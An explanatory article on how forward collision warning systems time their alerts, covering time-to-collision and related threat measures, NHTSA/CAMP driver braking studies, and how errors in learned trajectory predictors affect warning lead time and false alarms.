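# Learned Trajectory Prediction in Forward Collision Warning: How Prediction Error Affects Warning Time and False Alarms

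## How a forward collision warning decides to sound

A forward collision warning (FCW) system alerts a driver to an impending crash with something ahead, most often the back of another vehicle. The alert may be a tone, a flashing icon or a brief jerk of the brakes, but the driver must act to avoid the crash. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes itself when a crash is imminent, usually after a warning. Many cars combine FCW and AEB as stages of one function. Honda's 2003 system, the first in production to brake automatically, started with lights and sounds, then tugged the seat belt, and braked only once a collision looked unavoidable.

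In 1996, US police reported more than 1.8 million rear-end crashes, about a quarter of all the crashes they reported. These crashes caused roughly 2,000 deaths and 800,000 injuries. The figures come from *Development and Validation of Functional Definitions and Evaluation Procedures*, a 1999 report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle-safety regulator. The report attributes such crashes mainly to driver inattention.

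An inattentive driver needs time to look up and brake, so the alert has to sound seconds before impact, based on a forecast. The two vehicles may still be 50 metres apart at that point, and whether they would collide depends on what both drivers do next. The trajectory predictor, which makes the forecast, can be a simple equation from school physics or a neural network trained on recorded traffic. Most public information about warnings concerns predictors that use the simple equation.

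### One alert, from radar echo to brake pedal

Suppose a car doing 25 metres per second (90 km/h) comes up behind one doing 15 metres per second (54 km/h) in the same lane, with 50 metres between them. Engineers call the car with the warning system the ego vehicle and the one in front the lead vehicle. The closing speed, the rate at which the gap shrinks, is 10 metres per second.

The system first has to detect what is ahead. A radar in the nose of the car measures the distance to whatever reflects its signal and uses the shift in frequency to measure how fast that distance is changing. A camera behind the windscreen shows what the object is and which lane it is in. In the Driving Vision News interview *Mobileye Subject Matter Expert* (2025), Shimon Solodkin of Mobileye, a large supplier of camera systems, put the daytime range of the company's front camera at hundreds of metres. The range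 is shorter at night on low beams.

Tracking software joins these separate detections into one continuous object with a position, a speed and an acceleration. The acceleration is usually the least reliable of the three because the software has to infer it from changes in speed, and smoothing out the noise adds delay. The ego vehicle's motion is easier to determine. A specification for buses from the US Federal Transit Administration lists the speedometer, accelerometer, steering-angle sensor and brake-pressure sensor among the inputs.

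The system then needs two predictions, one for the lead vehicle and one for the ego vehicle. The international standards body ISO (2013) lists three kinds of input in its standard for these systems: the range to the vehicle ahead, the relative velocity, and whether that vehicle lies in the ego vehicle's trajectory. The third depends on the prediction for the ego vehicle and matters mainly on bends, where a slow truck in the next lane may be directly ahead of the car but outside its path. NHTSA handles this by limiting alerts to vehicles inside an "alert zone" along the car's anticipated path. The zone bends with the road, is at least as wide as the car and at most one 3.6-metre lane wide, and reaches 100 metres ahead or more.

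The software uses the two predicted paths to compute a single measure of the threat, such as the time left before impact. The alert sounds if that measure crosses a preset warning threshold. Other rules can suppress the alert, for instance at very low speed or when the driver is already braking.

The last step is the driver's reaction. In the track tests that NHTSA describes, 85 per cent of surprised drivers began to brake within 1.18 seconds of the alert. In a harder test, where drivers had been told to look for a dashboard light that did not exist, the 95th percentile was 1.52 seconds. The brakes need perhaps another 0.2 seconds to take effect. With a reaction time of 1.18 seconds, the ego vehicle in the example uses up nearly 14 of its 50 metres before it begins to slow.

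### Three ways to measure the threat

Here *d* is the gap, *v* is the ego vehicle's speed, *u* is the lead vehicle's speed, and *b* is the lead vehicle's deceleration, which is zero at constant speed.

Time to collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed:

TTC = d / (v − u)

For the two cars above, that is 50 / 10, or 5 seconds. Hayward introduced the measure in 1972, and *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still calls it the most used measure of its kind. TTC doesn't capture the risk of tailgating, because two cars five metres apart at the same speed have no closing speed and therefore an infinite TTC.

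Time headway covers that case. It is the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the spot where the lead vehicle is now:

time headway = d / v

Here the headway is 50 / 25, or 2 seconds. Headway does not depend on the lead vehicle's speed, so a short headway means the driver has little time to react to a sudden event, but it does not indicate whether one is likely. According to *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of several dozen such measures, regulators in several countries use headway to advise drivers and as a threshold for fines.

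Required deceleration is the constant braking that would just avoid contact if it began at once:

required deceleration = b + (v − u)² / 2d

With the lead vehicle holding its speed, the example gives 100 / 100, or 1 metre per second squared. This is gentle braking, about a tenth of *g*, the acceleration of gravity. The braking needed can differ between situations with the same TTC. A car approaching a stationary queue at 25 metres per second from 125 metres away also has a TTC of 5 seconds, but it must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared to stop in time.

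The formula holds if the lead vehicle is still moving when the gap closes. If the lead vehicle would stop first, the required deceleration becomes v² / 2(d + u²/2b), which adds the lead vehicle's stopping distance to the gap. *Forward Collision Warning Requirements Project* (Kiefer, Cassar and colleagues, 2003) switches between the two formulas.

### What the simple predictors assume about the other driver

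Calculating TTC as the gap divided by the closing speed assumes that neither driver will brake or accelerate. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* defines TTC more generally, as the earliest future time at which the distance between the two vehicles' predicted positions falls to zero, or infinity if their predicted paths never meet. These positions can come from any motion model, including a learned one, so the prediction method can change while the threat measure stays the same.

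The simplest model is constant velocity, which assumes that both vehicles keep their present speed and direction. It ignores any reaction by the other driver, such as braking for traffic further ahead or changing lanes. The next step up is constant acceleration. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes the version of TTC that uses this model, in which both vehicles hold their current acceleration and heading indefinitely. Under this assumption, a braking lead vehicle would stop and then reverse, so Kiefer and colleagues add that it stays stopped.

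The example shows how much the choice matters when the lead vehicle starts to brake moderately, at 1.5 metres per second squared (about 0.15 g). The table shows the same instant, with the gap and both speeds unchanged.

| Measure | Lead vehicle holds its speed | Lead vehicle brakes at 1.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| TTC, constant velocity | 5.0 s | 5.0 s |
| TTC, constant acceleration | 5.0 s | 3.9 s |
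| Time headway | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Required deceleration | 1.0 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |

A constant-velocity model does not account for the lead car's braking until the car's speed has changed. A constant-acceleration model responds at once, but it would also extend a brief tap on the brakes into a full stop. It also depends on acceleration, the quantity that the tracker estimates least accurately. Neither model accounts for intention, such as when the lead driver is about to brake because the car in front of them has just braked. Learned predictors are an attempt to account for it using the recent motion of several road users at once.

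Both models work best in plain car-following. The review finds that the validity of TTC is "greatly reduced" at intersections under most motion models, because vehicles there turn, yield and cross.

### How carmakers first set the timing

A threat measure still needs a threshold, and the right threshold depends on drivers. A warning that sounds too late leaves the driver unable to stop, while one that sounds too early alerts drivers who already had the situation under control. General Motors and Ford studied this problem through the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership (CAMP), whose first results are in the 1999 report for NHTSA. The guiding idea was that a warning should behave like an "ever-vigilant passenger" and sound only when a knowledgeable passenger would be alarmed.

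Until then, data on drivers in near rear-end crashes had come almost entirely from simulators. CAMP built a target that drivers could safely hit at a speed difference of up to 10 mph. It was a moulded replica of the back half of a car, mounted on an impact-absorbing trailer that a real car towed on a collapsible beam. On a closed track, 108 drivers from three age groups approached the target at 30 to 60 mph while it stood still or braked at up to 0.39 g. They waited until the last possible moment to brake, with instructions to brake normally in some trials and hard in others. CAMP ran more than 3,800 of these trials.

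The point where drivers chose to brake hard became the basis for the alert. An attentive driver who meant to brake normally would nearly always have done so by then, so an alert at that moment seldom feels premature, and hard braking can still prevent the crash. Later analysis of the enlarged data supported this reasoning. Across 17 combinations of speed and deceleration, the median required deceleration at the start of "hard" braking closely matched the 95th percentile for "normal" braking.

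A regression turned the data into a formula. In units of g, with speeds in metres per second, the typical driver starts hard braking when the required deceleration reaches

0.165 + 0.685 b + 0.00877 (v − u), less 0.080 if the lead vehicle is moving.

For the example with the lead vehicle at steady speed, this gives 0.17 g, which is reached at a gap of about 30 metres. The distance lost to reaction time is added to that gap. NHTSA also set outer limits for any warning system. The "too early" limit uses the slower reaction time, and the "too late" limit uses the faster reaction time and drivers' demonstrated hard braking. For the same two cars, ignoring brake and display delays, those limits fall at gaps of roughly 45 and 23 metres, which leaves a window of about two seconds for the alert.

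In a surprise test, the lead vehicle braked at about 0.37 g, without brake lights, in front of distracted drivers. The alert prompted 104 of the 108 drivers to respond in a way that avoided the target.

The formula is hard to use in practice because it requires an accurate, real-time measurement of the lead vehicle's deceleration. CAMP had this measurement because its two test cars shared data over a radio link. A car on the road would have to sense the deceleration itself, which Kiefer and colleagues considered difficult with the equipment of 2003. They tested another 72 drivers, added approaches to a slower vehicle moving at constant speed, and looked for a model that required less information. The combined database held 3,536 braking trials.

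What worked was the inverse of TTC, closing speed divided by gap. There is a mathematical reason to expect it to matter. While the ego vehicle holds its speed and the lead vehicle is still moving at the point of contact, 1/TTC is the rate at which required deceleration grows, as a fraction of itself. At a TTC of 5 seconds the braking a driver needs is rising by 20 per cent per second; at 2 seconds, by half. The new model estimates the probability *p* that a situation belongs with the "hard" braking trials and not the "normal" ones:

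p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = −6.092 + k (v − u)/d + 0.1195 v

The factor k is 12.584 if the lead vehicle moves at a steady speed and 18.816 if it is braking. Different constants apply if it is stationary. The model is called the "3-Tiered Inverse Time-To-Collision Model" because the system only has to determine which of these three states the lead vehicle is in. The suggested threshold is p = 0.75.

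The report's appendix gives the whole calculation as sample code, which its developers had not tried in a vehicle. The code first projects both vehicles forward through the reaction and brake delay at constant acceleration, then adds the braking distance from the model. For the two cars in the example, with no delay for the display, it gives an alert at a gap of 44 metres if the lead vehicle is assumed to hold its speed. At a gap of 50 metres, the alert is therefore still 0.6 seconds away. If the lead vehicle is instead assumed to be braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, the alert distance increases by about 25 metres to 69 metres, and the warning is already overdue at 50 metres.

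The inverse-TTC model did slightly better than the required-deceleration model, despite its coarser input. Kiefer and colleagues counted a prediction as early if it came before the point where the driver in that trial had braked normally, and as late if stopping from there would take harder braking than most drivers had used in the 1999 tests. The inverse-TTC model was early in 4.4 per cent of trials and late in 4.6 per cent, compared with 6.9 and 9.0 per cent for the required-deceleration model. Both models did worse with drivers who meant to steer around the obstacle. In about 16 per cent of ordinary last-second lane changes, the inverse-TTC model would have indicated that braking was needed before the driver turned the wheel.

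Kiefer, Cassar and colleagues (2005) tested the required-deceleration timing again in a larger surprise experiment, reported in *Forward Collision Warning Requirements Project Tasks 2 and 3a Final Report*. Each of 260 drivers faced one unexpected event, with a professional in the passenger seat who had a second brake pedal and steering wheel. The professional had to step in for 13.2 per cent of drivers without a warning and 6.8 per cent with one. The warning had a measurable benefit only for drivers whose task drew their eyes down, such as dialling a phone, and not for distracted drivers who were looking at the road.

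These are good experiments, but they took place on straight, dry, level track behind a single lead vehicle. The comparison of the two models over a wider range of speeds also assumed perfect knowledge of distances, speeds and accelerations, so the results hardly account for sensor and prediction error. *Development of a kinematic-based forward collision warning algorithm*, a later study of 111 braking events in Tongji University's driving simulator in Shanghai, found that CAMP's linear regression formula warns too late when the lead vehicle brakes unusually hard or the closing speed is high. A two-piece formula, with one non-linear piece, predicted drivers' braking better.

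### What cars on sale use today

Carmakers publish little about how their systems decide to sound a warning. According to *BADAS* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2025), the most direct recent description, current systems typically combine radar and camera with physics-based models that calculate time to collision. The paper comes from Nexar, a dashcam company outside the industry's main suppliers that offers a learned alternative. It cites only one reference for this description, but the description fits the little that can be checked. Nexar's own model estimates the probability of a collision directly from video frames, without predicting paths.

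According to Tessie's *APP w260 collisionWarningEvent*, a third-party listing of one of Tesla's internal alert codes, a warning is based on the object's distance, relative speed and relative acceleration, the car's own speed, the driver's reaction time, the deceleration needed to prevent a collision, and the sensitivity setting. The listed inputs closely match those of the CAMP method. The listing does not specify whether Tesla predicts the other vehicle's motion with a formula or a neural network.

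Owner's manuals are vaguer, and neither Kia nor Mopar, which hosts the manuals for Ram trucks, explains how the risk is computed. According to Kia's *Forward Collision-Avoidance Assist warning message and brake control*, warnings and braking depend on the "level of risk" of a frontal collision, and the driver can choose an early, normal or late first warning. Mopar describes a calculation that uses data from the forward sensors and the brake controller.

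These cars certainly use neural networks for perception, the first step in issuing a warning. In the 2025 interview with Driving Vision News, Solodkin described networks that detect vehicles and pedestrians, label the image pixel by pixel and trace the centre line of every lane at once. He did not say how Mobileye predicts the movement of other vehicles for a warning, so whether a learned trajectory predictor times the alert in any of these makers' cars remains undisclosed. The manuals' wording is consistent with either answer. Ram's "probability of a forward collision", for example, could be calculated by a neural network or by dividing one radar reading by another.

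## Prediction error and which parts of it matter for a warning

Like the constant-velocity equation, a learned trajectory predictor uses past motion to predict future positions, but its rule comes from data. Engineers give a neural network the first few seconds of a traffic recording, compare its predictions with what the vehicles did next, and adjust the network's weights to reduce the difference. After millions of repetitions, they stop adjusting the weights and run the network on live tracks.

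### From tracks to a forecast

*STRAP* (Ning, Bian and colleagues, 2025) describes a highway predictor with a typical design. Its input is three seconds of tracking data for one target vehicle and the vehicles around it, six on average and 15 at most. Each track lists position, velocity, acceleration, dimensions, vehicle type and lane.

A recurrent layer encodes each track as a summary of 64 numbers, which it updates at each successive time step. A car that has been slowing for a second ends up with a different summary from a car moving at steady speed.

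An attention layer then combines the summaries of neighbouring vehicles. For each pair of vehicles *i* and *j* it computes a relevance score *s*, and it converts the scores into weights:

w_ij = e^(s_ij) / Σ_k e^(s_ik)

The sum runs over every vehicle *k* in the group, so the weights for vehicle *i* add up to 1. With a score of 2 for the car directly ahead and 0 for two others, the weights are 0.79 and about 0.11 each. The new summary for vehicle *i* is the weighted sum of the group's summaries. The model learns the scores during training. A similar layer weights the moments of the recent past. *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same parts in a predictor built for FCW, but combines information across neighbouring vehicles before combining it across time.

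The last layer turns the summary into a forecast. The simplest form is a single path, which is the main output of Hu and colleagues' network. Xu, Cheng and Sester (2026), in *MoCAR*, output six paths per vehicle, each with a probability. Ning and colleagues output a distribution for each future time step, a two-dimensional bell curve with a centre and a spread in each direction. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026) points out that many current networks produce a separate distribution for each time step, so there is no way to sample a whole path from them. This is a drawback for warnings because the chance that two vehicles touch at some point in the next four seconds depends on whole paths.

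Such a network can anticipate a car's movements because it combines information about neighbouring vehicles. When the front car in a line of three brakes, a network trained on many such queues can predict that the middle car will slow down, about one driver reaction time before that car's own motion changes. A network can anticipate cut-ins in a similar way. *A Novel Deep Neural Network for Trajectory Prediction in Automated Vehicles* (Alipour Sormoli, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its method with a car behind a slower one on a two-lane road. The following car is likely to move into the other lane, but likely to stay in its own if the two speeds are equal. For a driver in the other lane, this move is a cut-in, and the only early sign of it is the speed difference between the two cars. When Ning and colleagues removed the layer that links vehicles from their network, its average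 error over horizons of 1 to 5 seconds rose by 14.6 per cent.

### How researchers score a forecast

Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and true positions over the *T* time steps of the horizon. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

ADE = (1/T) Σ_t |predicted position at t − true position at t|

FDE = |predicted position at T − true position at T|

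For a predictor with *K* paths, benchmarks usually keep only the path closest to what happened:

minADE_K = the smallest ADE among the K paths

minFDE_K = the smallest FDE among the K paths

Argoverse 2, a widely used urban benchmark, also uses a miss rate, which *Pivot-Centric Trajectory Prediction* (2026) defines as the share of cases in which minFDE is above 2 metres. Highway studies tend to report the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error across all vehicles at a given horizon.

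The earlier example, in which the lead vehicle brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, illustrates these scores. Suppose a predictor outputs two paths for that vehicle, one holding its present speed, with a probability of 80 per cent, and one braking at 1.3 metres per second squared, with a probability of 20 per cent. The table gives the error of each path in metres.

| Path | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | ADE | FDE |
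|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady speed (80%) | 0.75 | 3.0 | 6.75 | 12.0 | 5.6 | 12.0 |
| Braking (20%) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.75 | 1.6 |

The predictor's minADE is 0.75 metres and its minFDE is 1.6 metres, so Argoverse 2 would count the prediction as a hit. But a warning based on the more probable path would use a position 12 metres wrong after four seconds. It would also use a time to collision of 5.0 seconds, the same as with constant velocity, instead of 3.9 seconds.

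### Current accuracy

Most highway results come from two datasets. NGSIM contains recordings from cameras above two busy California highways, and highD contains drone footage of German motorways. Ning and colleagues compared their network with a constant-velocity model on both datasets. The table gives the RMSE in metres.

| Horizon | NGSIM, constant velocity | NGSIM, learned | highD, constant velocity | highD, learned |
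|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 3 s | 2.87 | 1.61 | 1.49 | 0.18 |
| 5 s | 6.25 | 3.52 | 3.86 | 0.91 |

Learned prediction cuts the five-second error by nearly half on NGSIM and by three quarters on highD. Errors are fairly safe to compare within one study like this, but not between studies. *X-TRACK* (2025) reports an error of 6.67 metres at 5 seconds on NGSIM for a learned predictor, which is worse than Ning and colleagues' constant-velocity baseline. At 2 seconds on highD, *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026) reports 0.79 metres, while Ning and colleagues report 0.05 metres. Differences that large probably come more from how each group selected and smoothed the data than from the networks.

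The predictor built for FCW has the same problem. Hu and colleagues report an ADE of 0.73 metres on NGSIM, but over a horizon of only 1.2 seconds. Their constant-velocity baseline has an ADE of 2.62 metres over that horizon, while Ning and colleagues measured 0.59 metres for constant velocity at 1 second. These two constant-velocity figures are almost certainly not measures of the same thing. Hu and colleagues also give two different figures for highD, 0.42 metres in the text and 0.67 metres in a table.

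City traffic is harder to predict because vehicles turn, yield and stop. Argoverse 2 has 250,000 scenes from six cities, and predictors use five seconds of history to forecast the next six seconds. On its test set, Xu and colleagues report a minADE of 0.62 metres, a minFDE of 1.17 metres and a miss rate of 13 per cent for the best of six predicted paths. These figures are close to the best in their comparison. For the single most probable path, the ADE is 1.61 metres and the FDE is 4.08 metres. The miss rate was higher in sharp turns, at 28 per cent in validation scenes where the vehicle turned by at least 45 degrees, compared with 12 per cent in the rest.

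### Errors along the lane and across it

None of these scores depends on the direction of the error, but a warning does. For example, two predictors both have an ADE of exactly 1 metre if every prediction is wrong by 1 metre, even if one errs only along the lane and the other only across it. In this example, the system warns about anything in NHTSA's widest alert zone, which is 3.6 metres across.

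When a car closes on a slower car in the same lane at 10 metres per second, the along-lane error shifts the predicted moment of contact by 0.1 seconds. The across-lane error has no effect here because each car is about 1.8 metres wide, so the two still overlap after a sideways shift of 1 metre.

If a slow truck, 2.5 metres wide, is in the middle of the next lane, its near side is 0.55 metres outside the alert zone. An along-lane error can't bring the predicted truck inside the zone, but an across-lane error of 1 metre towards the ego vehicle puts it 0.45 metres inside and causes a false alarm.

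A car cutting in at a sideways speed of 1 metre per second is the worst case for the across-lane predictor. If the predicted path is 1 metre too far out, the predictor puts the car in the zone one second late.

| Situation | 1 m error along the lane | 1 m error across the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Slower car in the same lane | Alert 0.1 s early or late | Alert on time |
| Slow truck in the next lane | No alert | False alarm if the error points inwards |
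| Car cutting in | Alert about 0.1 s early or late | Alert about 1 s early or late |

These would be very different products, since one is slightly imprecise about timing and the other is precise with the car ahead but unreliable about everything in the next lane. According to *Measuring What Matters* (2025), simple error scores are often sufficient where vehicles interact little, as on highways. That seems to overrate these scores for warnings, because all three situations are ordinary highway driving.

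The along-lane error matters more when the closing speed is low. At 2 metres per second, an error of 1 metre changes the predicted time to collision by half a second. At an intersection, the roles of along-lane and lateral error can also reverse, because an error along a crossing car's lane can change whether the two vehicles are predicted to meet at all.

Fortunately, prediction errors on highways are mostly along the lane. Alipour Sormoli and colleagues are among the few who report the two directions separately. On highD at 5 seconds, their RMSE was 0.94 metres along the lane and 0.28 metres across it. Lane markings help reduce the sideways error by providing a fixed reference. Sideways position also usually needs to be more accurate, as *Physical spline for denoising object trajectory data* (2025) notes, because it determines whether an object is in the lane.

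### Bias, spread and rare large errors

ADE also doesn't show the direction of an error. A predictor that always places the lead vehicle 1 metre too far ahead has the same ADE as one that places it 1 metre too far or too near at random. The constant bias makes every alert late by a similar amount, and engineers who know about it can correct it by moving the threshold. Moving the threshold can't remove random error, which makes some alerts late and others early. Random error also tends to cause false alarms, because the system repeats its forecast several times a second and a single forecast that places the lead vehicle too near is enough to trigger an alert.

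*How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) measured this directly by predicting the paths of drivers changing lanes near a crash site. None of the test cases involved a real collision, so the study counted a "false crash" whenever a predicted path ran into another vehicle's true path. At 5 seconds, a network with a single output had an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.80 metres and a false-crash rate of 3.1 per cent. A network that drew random samples had a similar ADE of 0.84 metres but a false-crash rate of 5.1 per cent. The comparison is slightly unfair to the sampling network, because a case counted against it if any of its 20 samples crashed. However, the study's own network also drew 20 samples, with a tighter spread, and had an ADE of 0.71 metres and a false-crash rate of 1.9 per cent.

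Training introduces a less obvious bias. A network that outputs one path and minimises squared error learns to predict the average of what happened in similar situations. Suppose the lead driver brakes at 6 metres per second squared in 2 per cent of such situations and holds speed in the rest. The average deceleration is 0.12 metres per second squared, which moves the predicted position back by about a quarter of a metre after two seconds. If the driver does brake, the true position is 12 metres back. The prediction is accurate to about a quarter of a metre in 98 per cent of cases, but in the other 2 per cent it always places the lead vehicle too far ahead, which delays the alert.

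A mean error can hide a few large errors. A hundred forecasts that are each wrong by 0.7 metres have almost the same mean error as 99 that are wrong by 0.5 metres and one that is wrong by 20. Their RMSEs are 0.7 and 2.1 metres, because squaring gives large errors more weight. Some large errors, however, come from faults in the recording. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found recorded tracks that deviated from smooth curves by more than a metre and traced the deviations to timing jitter and tracking faults.

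*Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) argues that having fewer large errors could be useful for a warning even if the mean error barely improves. It also cautions that fewer large errors are not evidence of fewer crashes. Separate tests are needed to determine whether lower displacement error leads to better decisions.

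### Near and far horizons

On NGSIM, Ning and colleagues' prediction error at 5 seconds is almost ten times their error at 1 second. The errors between these two horizons matter most for a warning, because at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, NHTSA's limits put the alert roughly 2.3 to 4.5 seconds before contact. A forecast for one second ahead comes too late to be useful, since the driver needs about that long to react. Hu and colleagues predict only 1.2 seconds ahead, so anticipating a later conflict requires additional extrapolation.

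The effect of a prediction error also depends on how far ahead the forecast is. If the five-second forecast misses a conflict, the next few forecasts can still detect it before the alert is due, but if the forecast for two or three seconds ahead misses it, the alert is already late. When the five-second forecast predicts a false conflict and triggers the alert, however, later corrections can't take the alert back.

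If sideways errors followed a bell curve with a spread of 0.28 metres, the error Alipour Sormoli and colleagues report at 5 seconds, the truck in the next lane would appear to enter the alert zone about one time in 40. At 2 seconds their error is 0.10 metres, and the chance would be negligible. Real errors don't fit a bell curve this neatly, because they are small for vehicles that keep their lane and large for those that leave it.

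### Why best-of-K scores flatter a predictor

Outputting several paths avoids the averaging problem, because one of them can represent hard braking at a low probability. But it makes the usual scores misleading. These count only the path closest to the true one, which can't be identified until the true path is known. On Argoverse 2, Xu and colleagues' FDE at 6 seconds is 1.17 metres for the best of six paths and 4.08 metres for the most probable one. *PanguMotion* (2026) treats the score for the most probable path as the measure of practical decision-making, and the best-of-six score as a measure of coverage. The study of lane changes near crashes instead averaged the error over all 20 samples, because taking the minimum rewards "lucky" ones.

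Adding a path can never make a best-of-K score worse, so a predictor gains by spreading its paths out. Training often encourages the same spread. Xu and colleagues use a "winner-takes-all" rule, which corrects the position of only the closest path. Training therefore barely penalizes a stray path through the ego vehicle's lane, but that path could set off a false alarm in a system that reacts to any of the six paths.

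Coverage still matters, because a system can't warn of braking if its predictor never proposes a braking path. But the system also needs a realistic probability for each path. *AI2-Active Safety* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) computes a separate TTC for each predicted path and weights it by the path's probability. For the two-path example, this gives an 80 per cent chance of a TTC of 5.0 seconds and a 20 per cent chance of 4.0 seconds. A system that warns when there is at least a 10 per cent chance of a TTC below 4.5 seconds would sound the alert. If the network had given the braking path a probability of 5 per cent, the system would not warn, even though the predicted positions and minADE would be the same.

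It is unclear how far to trust these probabilities. Xu and colleagues state that they evaluated theirs for ranking the paths, not for calibration. If the probabilities were calibrated, paths given a 20 per cent probability would come true about one time in five.

### Why dangerous driving is scarce in the data

Hard braking and near-crashes are rare on the road, so they are rare in recordings. The highD dataset covers about 110,000 vehicles, but each is recorded for only about 420 metres, or about 14 seconds at motorway speed. The total distance is 45,000 kilometres, roughly what three drivers cover in a year, and most drivers go years without a crash. Ning and colleagues extracted 7.7 million training and test samples from NGSIM, but the recordings are short, so most of the samples must be overlapping slices of the same journeys.

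*SAIL* (2026) describes a long-tail problem in which most samples show smooth lane-following or gradual slowing, and accuracy drops sharply in the rare, risky cases. Ning and colleagues measured the drop on NGSIM. Their average error over five seconds was 1.87 metres in ordinary scenes and 3.53 metres in scenes they classed as one second from a collision. Giving risky scenes extra weight in training had reduced the latter error only slightly, from 3.61 metres.

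Learned predictors can be less accurate than a constant-velocity model in unusual situations. *SIREN-Bench* (2026) tested nine predictors on generated scenes in which traffic reacts to an emergency vehicle. The constant-velocity model had a mean RMSE of 5.56 metres at 5 seconds. The seven neural networks had mean RMSEs of 7.77 to 14.75 metres, although at least four of them had not been trained on such scenes.

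One remedy is to add dangerous cases. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) generates crashes and near-crashes from ordinary scenes in nuScenes, an urban driving dataset. *From Cues to Horizons* (Ning, Bian and colleagues, 2026) instead uses SHRP2, a dataset that includes real crashes and near-crashes on urban streets. Their newer network's five-second minFDE on SHRP2 was 29.1 per cent lower than that of existing predictors, but this is again a best-of-K score.

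More data of the usual kind would not necessarily help, because in nearly every recorded conflict somebody braked or steered in time. A network trained on such recordings may learn to predict that conflicts will be avoided, which would again bias its forecasts towards late warnings.

### The ego vehicle's own path

The benchmarks above cover only forecasts of other vehicles, but the ego vehicle's forecast affects the predicted gap just as much. That gap is the lead vehicle's predicted position minus the ego vehicle's, so an error of 1 metre in either position changes it by 1 metre. If both positions have independent errors of about 1 metre, the typical error in the gap is about 1.4 metres.

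The prediction of the ego vehicle's own path can easily be the larger source of lateral error. Suppose the system assumes that the ego vehicle will go straight when the road has just begun to bend with a radius of 1,250 metres. The predicted path is then off by 1 metre at a distance of 50 metres, and by 4 metres at 100 metres. Four metres is more than a full lane, so the system can wrongly place the car ahead outside its path and a truck in the next lane inside it, even if it predicts the motion of both perfectly.

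Wu and colleagues tested the effect by changing only the assumption about the ego vehicle's future path. Their network uses that path as an input when it predicts the other vehicles' paths, so a poor assumption also makes those predictions worse. Over 50 frames, or 5 seconds at NGSIM's frame rate, the ADE was 0.74 metres when they assumed the ego vehicle would keep its recent average acceleration and turning rate, 1.00 metre when they assumed it would keep the latest values, and 1.49 metres when they assumed a constant velocity. In one dense scene, the most likely TTC to a neighbouring car was about 5 seconds under the first assumption and about 4.5 seconds when the system continually replanned the ego path.

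An FCW system has to predict where the ego vehicle will go if the driver does nothing, which is not always the most accurate forecast. Most drivers who approach a slower car will brake, and a well-trained network would predict this. The system would then predict no collision and give no alert, even to a driver who is looking at a phone. Recordings of attentive drivers also contain few examples of a driver who does not respond.

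## Warning lead time and how prediction error shortens it

Warning lead time is the time from the alert to the impact that would occur if the driver did nothing. It depends on how the vehicles move after the alert, so engineers can determine it exactly only in hindsight or in a simulation. When the driver brakes in time, no impact occurs, so engineers have to estimate when it would have happened, for example by assuming that the ego vehicle kept its speed.

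The time to collision (TTC) at the alert is the system's estimate of the lead time. The two are equal if the prediction is right, but if the system assumes constant velocity while the lead vehicle brakes, impact comes sooner than the TTC indicates. The prediction horizon, or how far ahead the system predicts, can be much longer than the lead time. A system with a five-second horizon may still wait until 2.5 seconds before impact to issue an alert.

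In *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (2025), several annotators marked a "time of alert" in each video, the earliest moment when a focused human can recognise the danger. The time from that mark to the collision is the lead time an attentive observer could have given. A real system's alert may come before or after the mark.

### How much time a driver needs

A lead time is long enough if it covers both the driver's reaction and the braking. In this section *v* stands for the closing speed. If the lead vehicle keeps a constant speed, the gap shrinks by *v* × *r* during a reaction time of *r* seconds, and braking at a constant deceleration *a* takes up another *v*²/2*a*. Dividing the total by *v* gives

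needed lead time = r + v / 2a

A driver who reacts in 1.2 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 2.2 seconds of warning at a closing speed of 10 metres per second and 3.2 seconds at 20 metres per second.

Hu and colleagues consider a lead time of 1.8 seconds sufficient for safe braking because the average driver reacts within 1.5 seconds, but this reasoning leaves out the time needed to brake. At the same deceleration, the remaining 0.3 seconds would be enough to remove a closing speed of only 3 metres per second.

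Reaction times vary considerably with the type of alert and with what the driver is doing. Forkenbrock, Snyder and colleagues (2011), in *A Test Track Protocol for Assessing Forward Collision Warning Driver-Vehicle Interface Effectiveness*, first tested eight people in a parked car who were expecting alerts and had to brake as soon as they noticed one. They took 0.5 to 0.6 seconds on average when a motor tugged the seat belt, 0.7 to 0.8 seconds with a sound but no tug, and about 1.1 seconds with only a light. These times are close to the minimum because nobody had to look up or work out what was wrong.

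The main test used 64 drivers on a closed track. Each followed another car while reading numbers from a display beside the passenger's headrest. The car in front then swerved away and revealed a stationary inflatable car, and most drivers received an alert at a TTC of 2.1 seconds. The target stood still, so 2.1 seconds was also the lead time. The table gives mean times measured from the alert or, for drivers who received none, from when it would have sounded. It combines alerts with and without an added light because the light made no significant difference.

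| Alert | Eyes back on the road | Foot on the brake | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a light only | 1.44 s | 1.89 s | 0 of 16 |
| Sound | 1.11 s | 1.52 s | 2 of 16 |
| Seat-belt tug | 0.89 s | 1.30 s | 8 of 16 |
| Sound and seat-belt tug | 0.71 s | 1.18 s | 7 of 16 |

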